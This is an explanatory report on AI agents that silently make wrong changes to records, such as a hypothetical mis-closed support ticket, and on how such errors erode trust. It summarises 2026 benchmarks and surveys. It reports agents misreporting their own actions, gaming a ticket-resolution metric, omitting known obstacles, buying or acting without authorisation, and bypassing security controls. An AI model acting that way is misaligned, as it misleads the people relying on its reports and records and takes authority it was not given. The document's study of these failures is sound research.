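# Loss of user trust after silent errors by AI systems, and its effect on the surrounding work

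## What is a silent wrong change, and what does it mean to trust a workflow?

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can close a customer's case, edit a file or issue a refund. A silent error occurs when the agent makes such a change wrongly and no error message or odd-looking entry alerts the people who depend on the record. They continue to rely on the incorrect record in their work. When they find the mistake, they have to decide how much else to distrust: the single entry, the agent, or the whole process around it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and other trained staff in mind. Agents that change shared office records are much newer, but the terms from that research fit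 them fairly well.

### One ticket out of 400

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and opens a support ticket for each problem customers report. An AI system reads the messages on 400 tickets a week and updates each ticket's status. Other people's work depends on that status. The billing department charges for support once a ticket is marked resolved. A staff member calls customers whose tickets have stayed open for three days. Managers receive a monthly report on how many problems the support desk has resolved and how quickly.

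A system's *state* is what it currently records as true, such as a ticket's status, an account balance or the contents of a file. Zendesk's *About the ticket lifecycle and ticket statuses*, a help page from a maker of ticketing software, describes a typical path: a ticket arrives as New, becomes Pending while the support worker waits for the customer, moves to Solved when the worker has dealt with the problem, and changes to Closed automatically some days later. Each change of status is a *state change*, which software can make with a few lines of code. The sample script in Zendesk's *Closing stale tickets with the Tickets API* sets a ticket to "solved" and, in the same request, posts a public comment explaining that a script did so. The comment is a separate field, so a script could change the status without giving the customer any explanation.

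A *workflow* is a chain of steps, done by people or software, in which later steps use the state that earlier ones left. Billing, the telephone calls and the monthly report are all *downstream steps* of the status update. *Zendesk Ticket Basics*, from the staff handbook of the software company GitLab, describes a support workflow based on status and elapsed time. After 14 days in Pending, a ticket triggers a notification and becomes Solved, and after 7 days in Solved it becomes Closed. Reporting also depends on the status field. In an August 2022 post, *Improve Closed Status Automation and Extend Ticket Closing Beyond 28 Days*, a Zendesk customer asked for more time before solved tickets close, so that staff could still correct them for the monthly figures.

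Suppose one of the 400 goes wrong. On Monday a bakery reports that the software puts the wrong tax rate on its invoices, and a support worker suggests changing a setting. On Tuesday the bakery's owner replies, "Thanks, I'll try that tonight." The AI system classifies the message as confirmation that the problem is fixed and marks the ticket as resolved, but the new setting does not help.

From here on, every other step works as designed. On Thursday the bakery is missing from the list of customers to call, because its ticket no longer counts as open. On Friday the billing department charges it for an hour of support. The monthly report counts the problem as settled in one day, which makes the desk look slightly faster than it was. By default, Zendesk closes a ticket four days after it is marked Solved. Until then, a reply from the customer reopens it. After that, a reply creates a follow-up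 ticket instead, and even an administrator can edit only some of the old ticket's fields. If the company uses these defaults, the bakery's ticket closes on Saturday. The owner, who does the books on Mondays, writes again two days too late. The company now has two tickets for one fault, and the first will permanently count as resolved.

The billing clerk, the caller and the managers relied on the status, as they were meant to, and never looked at the tax rate. Each of their steps also produced something new (an invoice, a call list, a figure in a report), and correcting the ticket would not correct any of these.

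### Wrong answers, crashes, silent changes and unauthorised ones

A *silent wrong change* is an incorrect change of state that an automated system makes without any signal that would lead the user to notice it. It is easy to confuse with other problems, and small variations on the bakery's ticket help show the difference.

Suppose the AI system could only answer questions in a chat. The support worker asks whether the bakery's problem is settled, and the system wrongly answers yes. The worker can open the ticket, see that the owner has not tried the fix yet, and ignore the answer. The ticket then stays open and the telephone call happens on Thursday. The worker might instead believe the answer and mark the ticket as resolved, with the same damage as before, but would have had a chance to catch the error before it reached the record.

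When a failure is visible, somebody knows that there is work left to do. For example, the system might crash halfway through Tuesday's batch, report that it cannot classify a ticket, or pass the ticket to a person. A visible failure can disrupt more work that day than the silent error did, since a crash may hold up all 400 tickets. A crash can also leave silent errors behind if the system had already written some wrong statuses and nobody checks for them.

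A silent wrong change gives the user no sign that anything went wrong. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on simulated office tasks, describes a small, fairly clear-cut example. An employee back from leave asks an agent to switch off the automatic reply on their email. The agent picks the right account and calls the right tool, but it passes the text "False" where the software needs the logical value false. Programs commonly treat any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stays on. The call returns no error, and the agent reports success, quoting the updated record as evidence. The employee could have read the whole exchange without finding anything wrong.

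Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for a mismatch between an agent's claim that it has completed a task and the actual state of the system, as distinct from a crash, a refusal or an explicit handoff. In one of Advani's examples, an airline's agent announces a $686 refund that it never made, and the database has no record of it. A silent wrong change is a related but different failure, since the AI system in the bakery's case did change something but told nobody. The difference hardly matters for the downstream steps, which start from a wrong state in both cases.

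Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, counts a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. By this definition, a failure is still silent if it is recorded in a log file that nobody reads. The same would be true of a note in the bakery's ticket history if people could find it only by opening the ticket and the "resolved" label gave them no reason to. Wu borrows the term *differential observability* from cloud computing research for cases where users suffer from a fault but the monitoring meant to catch it registers nothing.

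A correct change that nobody authorised is a different fault. Suppose the new setting does fix the bakery's tax problem, but company policy requires a support worker to confirm every fix before a ticket counts as resolved, and the AI system skips that step. The bill and the reported status are both correct, but the system used authority it did not have, and next time the outcome may be worse. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who call this "corrupt success", meaning the right end state reached by bypassing required checks or breaking procedure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites for its user, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. The record of the order was accurate, but the journalist had not asked Operator to buy anything.

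The two faults need different remedies, though they can occur together and people may well resent both. Comparing the record with the facts would reveal the bakery's wrong status but not the skipped confirmation, because in the second case the record matches the facts.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The support manager could avoid all this by reading every ticket. But reading 400 tickets a week at three minutes each takes 20 hours, a good part of the labour the company bought the system to save. So the manager has to trust the system to some extent.

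*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much later research uses this definition. Both conditions hold for the manager, who does not know which statuses are right and will have to answer for the wrong ones. Trusting a system therefore means expecting it to do what is needed when you cannot fully check it.

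*Reliance* means acting on a system's output without checking it. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Reliance comes in degrees, since the manager can read every ticket, one in ten, or none.

The billing clerk may never have dealt with the AI system and may not know that it exists. The clerk trusts the status column, and through it everyone and everything that writes to that column. Trusting a workflow means expecting each step to leave a state that the next step can safely use. One wrong ticket might lower that expectation for the AI system alone or for everything around it, and experiments are needed to find out which.

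Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Suppose the AI system gets 396 of its 400 statuses right each week. A manager who expects about four mistakes a week has calibrated trust, one who expects none overtrusts the system, and one who expects forty distrusts it. Calibrated trust can be low, and whether four mistakes a week are acceptable is a separate question that depends on how much harm they do.

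Lee and See add two more measures of how well trust fits the system being trusted. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability. If an update raises the number of mistakes from four a week to forty and the manager's confidence barely changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A manager with high specificity might read everything the system does with tax complaints but let it resolve password problems unchecked, except in the week after an update, when the manager reads some of those too.

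Deciding how far to trust a system takes evidence, and silent errors do particular harm because they distort it. Lee and See sort the evidence into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A manager who cannot see the process has to judge by performance, and most of what the manager sees of performance is statuses the system itself wrote. A crash would have revealed a problem, but the bakery's ticket appears in the monthly report as a quick success. If anything, that should make the manager trust the system a little more.

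In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. The word implies no malice here, although it often does in writing about AI safety. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The support manager who stops reading tickets because the figures look good is moving towards misuse. The one who finds the bakery's ticket and goes back to reading all 400 may be moving towards disuse, depending on how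 many others are wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley also list how noticeable the indicators of an automated system's state are among the factors that affect how people monitor it. Here the indicator doesn't reveal the error, because a wrong "resolved" looks exactly like a right one. They also use the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. The term is useful here because the clerk did not decide to let a single field trigger an invoice.

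### Why people's answers and their behaviour come apart

Researchers usually measure trust either by asking people, typically to rate a statement such as "I trust the agent", or by observing how often people use the system or follow its advice (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). The two measures sometimes agree closely, but they can also differ so much that one group of researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

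Lee and See's sequence helps explain why people's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. Workload, time, effort and people's confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand also affect what they do. A clerk with 90 invoices to send by five o'clock will rely on the status column whether or not they trust it. An auditor may trust the system fully and still check a sample of tickets because the rules require it.

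*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* identifies three errors people make when choosing between automated and manual operation: they may not realise they have a choice, they may misjudge the value of either option, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Only the second has much to do with trust. A clerk who doesn't know that the full ticket history is one click away relies on the ticket's status because they know of no alternative, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal this.

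In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to studies that treat a programmer's acceptance of AI-written code as a measure of trust. They point out that many developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The same objection applies to the support desk. If the clerk keeps sending invoices after the bakery complains, that does not show that the clerk still trusts the workflow. A low trust score on a staff survey also does not show that anyone has started checking.

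### From answering to acting

Software was changing ticket statuses long before language models, and GitLab's 14-day rule is one example. Anyone can read that rule and see that it will go wrong when customers take longer than 14 days to reply. But when a system judges messages by their wording, people can't list in advance the cases it will get wrong.

The larger difference is how much the agent does before a person checks its work. Wang and colleagues observe that design guidance for AI mostly assumed a user who judges each output and then decides what to do with it. *Delegation*, or handing an agent a task together with the authority to carry it out, lengthens the time between checks. A manager who looks in once a week finds 400 finished changes. In Wang and colleagues' account, people choose that interval when they deploy the agent, and the same model can fail differently on the same task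 under a different arrangement. A better model might well make fewer mistakes at the support desk, but it would not by itself give anyone a chance to catch the remaining ones before the invoices go out.

Wang and colleagues also note that different people often delegate the work, suffer the harm and repair the damage. At the support desk, the manager delegated the work, and the bakery paid a charge that the billing clerk has to reverse. The clerk may learn only then that an AI system had been setting the statuses.

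## How often do AI systems make wrong changes without saying so?

The support desk example, with four mistakes in 400 tickets, was hypothetical. To get real figures, most researchers have built simulated workplaces where they know what the records should contain at the end. They let an AI system work there, then compare its records with the correct ones.

### Editing a document and then reversing the edit

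DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, is a large test of this kind. Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every edit in dozens of professions would be very expensive. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this expense in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse.

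IBM's explainer *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* illustrates the method with sheet music. The model is instructed to move a piece in G major up a perfect fourth, to C major, and then to move it back down. The final music should match the original, so any difference is an error. Laban and colleagues call such a pair of instructions a round trip. Each half runs in a fresh session, where the model has only the current files and the new instruction.

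The documents, which include subtitles, recipes and crystal structures, are real and come from 52 fields of work. One is the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back together in date order. It has to handle every entry twice, and each time it could drop the entry or change an amount. It also receives related files it doesn't need, such as the organisation's reimbursement policy, because a real office folder would contain those too.

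The main experiment chains ten round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. Each round trip starts from the document the previous one produced, so errors carry over unless the model happens to repair them. Most documents come with fewer than ten different edits, so the researchers repeat those in shuffled order to fill the chain. The score after 20 interactions compares the original document with the result of the tenth round trip.

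The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, because ordinary text comparison would treat a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter as tiny and a reshuffled ingredient list as large. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. It deducts nothing for writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g, but a lot for writing 800 g. A score of 75 out of 100 therefore means that a quarter of the weighted content no longer matches the original, not that a quarter of the words are wrong.

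A model that returned the file unchanged would appear to have reversed its edit perfectly. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify about 12,400 individual steps. It judged that the models had carried out the instruction fully or partly in 94% of them.

### What happened to the documents

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and all of them damaged documents. The table gives average scores for six of the models and the share of runs with at least one large error, which the researchers define as a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

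| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large error by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The widely quoted figure of 25% is the average loss for the top three models, while the average across all 19 was about 50%. The researchers count a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores 98 or more after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models met it. The models generally did better on repetitive, number-heavy files than on ordinary prose.

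A typical document went through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points in one. Such large errors made up at least 80% of the total damage for every model. The better models made large errors later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small ones. This is a problem for users who judge a system by its record so far, because they would typically see several clean edits in a row before a bad one.

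The kind of damage also changed as models improved. In the weakest models, missing content accounted for more than 70% of the loss. In the two Claude models, it accounted for only about a quarter, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Laban and colleagues point out that a deletion may be easier to notice because the document shrinks. A ledger with the right number of entries but a few wrong amounts looks correct until somebody adds it up. So a better model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them are hard to notice.

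Four OpenAI models did worse when they were given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. In the main experiment, a model had to write out each changed file in full, so it could garble a line it had no reason to touch. A model that can run code or replace a single phrase should avoid that. One likely reason the tools didn't help is that the edits required judgement about the content, which a short program can't supply, so the models often wrote the files out in full anyway. Another is that working through tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, said that many models begin to struggle at around 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the files for each DELEGATE-52 task come to about 15,000.

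### Why a good start predicts so little

A company trying out an AI system will usually test only a few edits. On DELEGATE-52, that would have ranked some models wrongly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost level after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 was 16 points ahead after 20. Extrapolating from the early scores would also have put them in the wrong order. If each model had kept losing the same proportion in every round trip, GPT-5 would have ended at 41 and Kimi K2.5 at 39, both lower than their actual scores.

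Models are hard to tell apart after one round trip, partly because large errors are rare. Each document has had only one chance to go badly wrong, and a model that fails one time in seven looks much like one that fails one time in six. After the first round trip, 15% of GPT-5's runs and 18.5% of Kimi K2.5's contained a large error. By the tenth, GPT-5 had the worse record.

GPT-5.4 also did worse when the edits varied. It finished at about 87 when it repeated one edit ten times, but at about 67 on the same sample of documents with the usual rotation of several edits. The results had been almost identical after the first round trip. Each new type of edit seems to cause its own kind of error, so a pilot project built around one routine task is a weak guide to how a system will handle a month of mixed work.

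Longer documents and irrelevant files also do more harm as the chain goes on. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points at the start and 6.3 by the end. In about 8% of the steps in the worst-scoring group, the instruction no longer made sense because an earlier error had damaged the material it referred to. In the chains that ran to 100 interactions, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7.

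### How far the 25% figure can be taken

Splitting a ledger and merging it again ten times is a way to measure errors, but it doesn't resemble ordinary office work, where an employee who wanted the old version back would open the saved copy. This round-trip test can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused an error, and a poor first edit can score well if it is easy to reverse. The test also leaves out edits that can't be undone, such as rewriting a letter in a friendlier tone, and all work other than editing.

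Some of the simplifications, such as having no person look at the document between steps, make the models look worse than they would in practice. Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. It also cautions against treating the basic tool setup as representative of such systems. Laban told IT Brew, in *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, that the figures do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction.

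Other simplifications make the models look better. The documents were short, every instruction was complete and unambiguous, and in about one step in six the model did only part of the edit, which probably made it easier to reverse. It is hard to say whether the models would do better or worse than this at any particular company.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often models leave wrong changes unmentioned. Its scoring programs compare only the documents, not what a model says about its edit, so the 25% covers wrong changes whether or not the model flagged them.

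The figure also comes from models that were current in early 2026. The newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5.4, from March, and the company's latest is now GPT-6.2. OpenAI's scores on the benchmark rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's models would probably do better, perhaps much better.

Tests from the second half of 2026 use other methods and don't produce a comparable number, but they find the same sort of fault. *DocOps* (2026) describes agents that make plausible local edits but lose track of the document as a whole, leaving pages out of order or breaking a spreadsheet's formulas. The agents often reread their output, but their checks were too general to catch the errors that mattered for the task. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests whether editing an Office file leaves the rest of it intact. It includes 50 tasks labelled easy, and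 each of the three systems tried on them failed at least one. *WordEval* (2026) covers eight agent systems working on Word files. Many had trouble with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several.

### Agents that act in other people's records

Consumer agents send email, book tables and spend money, so their mistakes can end up in other people's records. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tests these agents in a simulated world of invented restaurants, shops, clinics and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and telephone line. The world also includes invented people who reply to messages, and a simulated user who answers the agent's questions but never volunteers information.

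The researchers graded each run by reading the businesses' records and the mailboxes. They checked whether the booking existed, whether it was for the right person, what else had changed, and who could read each message. They then read the log of the agent's actions to see, for instance, whether it had asked before it paid.

Some of the tasks are traps. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the user hasn't approved for sending. The agent should ask first, and if it does, the user says no. Each trap is paired with a similar task in which going ahead is right, so an agent that refuses everything fails half the time. Claude Opus 5.5, with only a one-sentence instruction to act for its user, did something the user hadn't agreed to in 43 of 174 trap runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 of 169, GLM 5.3 Flash in 72 of 175, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant,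 in 46 of 174. The researchers then read each violation themselves and counted 15 clear harms for Claude Opus 5.5, 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GLM 5.3 Flash.

Fo did best, with 10 violations in 172 runs and no clear harms. But Fo is made by Wajo, which employs the researchers and designed the traps, so the comparison needs outside confirmation. OpenClaw also had fewer tools. The three models' results don't depend on how well Fo did, though, and an error rate of a quarter or more on traps drawn from ordinary life is high for systems released in 2026.

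The figure still isn't a rate of silent error, because most of these violations were unauthorised actions, like buying the journalist's eggs, rather than wrong records. Some weren't silent either. In one pattern, a model spent more than the user's limit and mentioned it afterwards. The researchers also chose situations likely to produce violations, so the rate across everyday errands could be much lower.

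One of Fo's safeguards removes private details from outgoing messages. In most of the messages it altered, it took out something the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates. These removals didn't change any graded outcome, but some recipients didn't get information they needed.

### When the summary is right and the record is wrong

The test most similar to the bakery's ticket is also the weakest evidence. Mostly Serious' *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong* is a digital agency's undated account of its own experiment on a fictional company with support tickets, billing records, work orders and internal messages. The agency had GPT-5.4 do the work through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it information in stages, with later messages correcting early information that was incomplete or wrong. The agency then checked whether the AI system had gone back and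 updated the fields that the new information affected.

In 32 of 36 runs, at least one record was still wrong. Billing conditions and credit reviews were most often left uncorrected. The AI system had often written a better summary that reflected the correction, but hadn't made the change in every field. A clerk working from the billing record would have sent out the wrong invoice, even though a manager could have read the right information in the summary.

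The agency then tried a general instruction to check and fix affected fields whenever new information arrived. Seven of nine runs failed with the instruction, compared with all nine without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 89% failure rate needs context, because all 36 runs came from two scenarios, a single wrong field counted as failure, and the agency sells the design of AI workflows, including tests of this kind. The test is still a clear example of a silent error by omission. The AI system left an old value in the billing record after learning that the value was out of date. A log of the system's changes would not show this error, because the system never changed the value.

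### What agents leave out of their reports

All these tests examine records. Other tests examine what agents tell people about their work, including whether they disclose errors. Advani's false successes, such as the refund an airline's agent announced but never made, fall into this second category.

AI companies measure this too. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that they behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The system card, a safety document released with the models, likewise describes them as "more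 likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Suppose an agent has to update 400 tickets from a spreadsheet it can't open. The failure is visible if the agent stops and says so, but the error is silent if it fills in the statuses from older notes and reports that it has finished. An agent that doesn't mention an obstacle may still have found a sound way around it, so the records aren't always wrong. But the person reading the report won't know to check them.

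The finding also shows that newer models aren't necessarily more candid. In an earlier and more serious case, OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October 2026 after internal tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model obscured or misrepresented its actions more often than earlier versions and acted without asking for authorisation.

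OpenAI now advises developers using GPT-6.2 to specify what the model should report. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that instruct the model to state any assumptions it made and to check with the user before taking an irreversible step.

### What nobody has counted

Researchers have measured several parts of the problem of silent wrong changes, usually one at a time and nearly always in simulation. The best evidence is on damage to documents over a long series of edits, although the figures are becoming dated. Evidence on unauthorised actions and unreported obstacles comes from companies testing their own products. Evidence on fields left out of date after a correction comes from one small experiment.

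None of these tests included a person acting as the user. Whether an error is silent depends partly on who is looking, and an accountant might spot a wrong total in Hack Club's ledger that a volunteer would miss. The tests therefore don't measure what share of wrong changes a user would have caught, or how long the rest would have gone unnoticed.

The evidence on live business records, such as ticket statuses and account balances, is anecdotal. Reddit complaints and user surveys can show what kinds of errors people run into, but not how often those errors occur, because nobody knows how many changes the same systems made correctly. The famous cases are also a poor guide to silent errors. The deletions of company databases at Replit and PocketOS became news because the damage was impossible to overlook. A ticket wrongly marked as resolved seldom makes the news, and if nobody finds the error,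 it won't appear in complaints or surveys either.

Companies could measure how often this happens by checking a random sample of records against the facts, but this is slow when errors are rare. If four of a week's 400 tickets are wrong and a support manager reads a random 40, the sample will include none of the wrong ones about two-thirds of the time.

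## Does a silent error cost more trust than a visible one?

A silent error doesn't reduce trust until somebody finds it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI assistant and answer again. Some assistants consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48%. The support manager similarly lacks feedback until the bakery's owner writes again.

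A visible error reduces trust straight away, even if someone fixes it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human advisor, who in some versions overlooked an invalid course. The advisor or an AI system then caught the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule. People who had seen the mistake still trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use the advisor again. The result might be different if the advisor were an AI system.

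The comparison therefore only makes sense from the moment the user discovers the error. There are good reasons to expect a silent error to reduce trust more from then on, and some indirect evidence that it does, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### What users of AI agents complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, excluding outages and problems the agent wasn't capable of solving. They built a list of failure types from samples of posts, then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection. This labeling identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, across 23 categories in seven groups.

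| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress 15.4%, wasting time or money 9.1%, stopping too early 4.5% |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction 13.0%, departing from the expected procedure 11.5%, making a poor plan 1.8%, not adapting to changes 0.5% |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions 10.3%, its surroundings 3.2%, its tools 3.1%, its sources 0.8% |
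| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task 7.5%, taking consequential steps without asking 4.2%, bypassing security controls 1.3%, asking needlessly 1.2%, acting outside its role 0.8%, misusing other agents 0.6% |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%, agreeing against the evidence 1.4%, excessive flattery or apology 1.3%, overrating its own work 0.5% |
| Privacy | 2.5% | Exposing information |
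| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Appearing to succeed without doing what the user wanted |

Silent wrong changes have no separate category. The closest category is agents misreporting their own actions, which accounts for one failure in ten. In one such post, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. Another post, which the researchers class as gaming, closely resembles the bakery's ticket. A team measured its agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix.

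As with other complaints, we can't tell from these posts how often each kind of failure happens. GPT-5.1 also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. When the researchers later asked a group of users which failures they had experienced, the ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

### Do hidden failures seem worse?

That group was made up of 73 frequent users of AI agents, nearly half of them software engineers. In July and August 2026, each person read about five of the 23 categories, with a short scenario for each. They rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

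People generally considered the categories that were harder to notice more serious. The correlation between ease of noticing and seriousness was -0.61, where -1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other and 0 that they were unrelated. People considered it both serious and hard to notice when an AI system bypassed security controls, took consequential steps without asking or misreported its own actions.

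Mittal and colleagues take this to mean that severity depends on how little of an agent's behaviour the user can see. The correlation can't establish that, because it compares different kinds of failure. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 for seriousness, and it would be serious even if the user watched it happen. Asking needless questions scored 1.93, and an agent can hardly do that unnoticed. A fairer test would describe the same failure twice, once with a warning and once without.

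Users' willingness to delegate similar tasks again is a closer measure of lost trust than how serious they consider a failure. The researchers single out only one category, the bypassing of security controls, as an unusual deterrent to delegating again. Willingness averaged 2.14 out of 5 for that category, about 0.9 points lower than for the other failures.

### People who had been through it minded less

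The survey also contains evidence that discovering a failure does less damage than people expect. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced that type of failure and 114 from people who hadn't but could imagine it happening in their work. The first group rated the failures 0.60 points less serious than the second did and was 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The gaps were larger, at 0.84 and 0.98 points, when the first group was compared with people who thought the failure would never happen to them.

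Mittal and colleagues link this to a pattern from research on risky choices, where people give more weight to a danger they read about than to one they learn about from experience. Another possible reason, based on the written answers, is that experienced users often knew how to repair the damage. When one participant's agent changed more than it was supposed to, the participant used git, which stores earlier versions of files, to see every change, discarded them all and redid the original fix by hand. That person called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

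The same participant was still willing to delegate, but also got into the habit of reading the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term change was to give the agent different instructions, which made up 36% of the changes they described. People tended to start checking the work themselves after misrepresentation or gaming, and to restrict the agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority. Those who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to propose new permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured better instructions and more checking.

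The milder ratings may partly reflect who took the survey. Everyone in it still used agents frequently, so anyone who had given up on them after a bad failure was missing. The two groups also rated different events. People with experience rated their own most recent case, which may have been minor, while the others rated a hypothetical one just after reading a vivid scenario.

Someone who never found out that their agent had misreported its actions would have answered that it hadn't happened to them. That probably explains some of the 0.48 points by which people with experience rated failures easier to notice. Errors also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Git makes it easy to undo a change to a file, but the billing clerk can't withdraw an invoice that the bakery has already read.

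### What to conclude from one wrong ticket

In one of the survey's scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from real posts, a coding agent reports that it has created one file and updated three others. The user finds the new file empty and the other three unchanged. The user redoes the work, then re-checks every other "success" message from that session. Re-checking everything after one discovery takes a lot of effort, but it can be a rational response.

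Suppose the support manager reads a random 20 of the week's 400 tickets and finds one that the AI system has wrongly marked as resolved. The best estimate for the whole week is then 20 wrong tickets, including 19 that nobody has found. This estimate is very rough, because at the 95% confidence level, one error in a sample of 20 is compatible with anything from 1 to 97 wrong tickets, or nearly a quarter of the week's total.

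Earlier checks would help a great deal. If the manager has read 20 random tickets a week for ten weeks and this is the first error, the observed error rate is one in 200, and the best estimate falls to two wrong tickets a week. Knowing the cause helps too. If the system mistook "I'll try that tonight" for a confirmation, the manager can search for similar replies and leave the other tickets alone. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of 106 papers that people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. A manager who finds no pattern has no reason to rule out any ticket.

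The manager learned of the bakery's error because the owner wrote again, not through a random check, so there is no sample from which to calculate an error rate. The manager also doesn't know what share of customers with wrongly closed tickets complain. If all of them do, one complaint means one error, but if only one in 20 does, it suggests about 20.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed about 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. At that rate, one complaint would represent about five failures. But a chatbot user who notices a bad answer can leave, whereas a customer who has the wrong tax rate and pays for support has good reason to write back. The finding is a reason not to rely on complaint counts, but it would be a mistake to use the 79% to estimate a support desk's failures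 from its complaints.

### When no warning stops meaning that all is well

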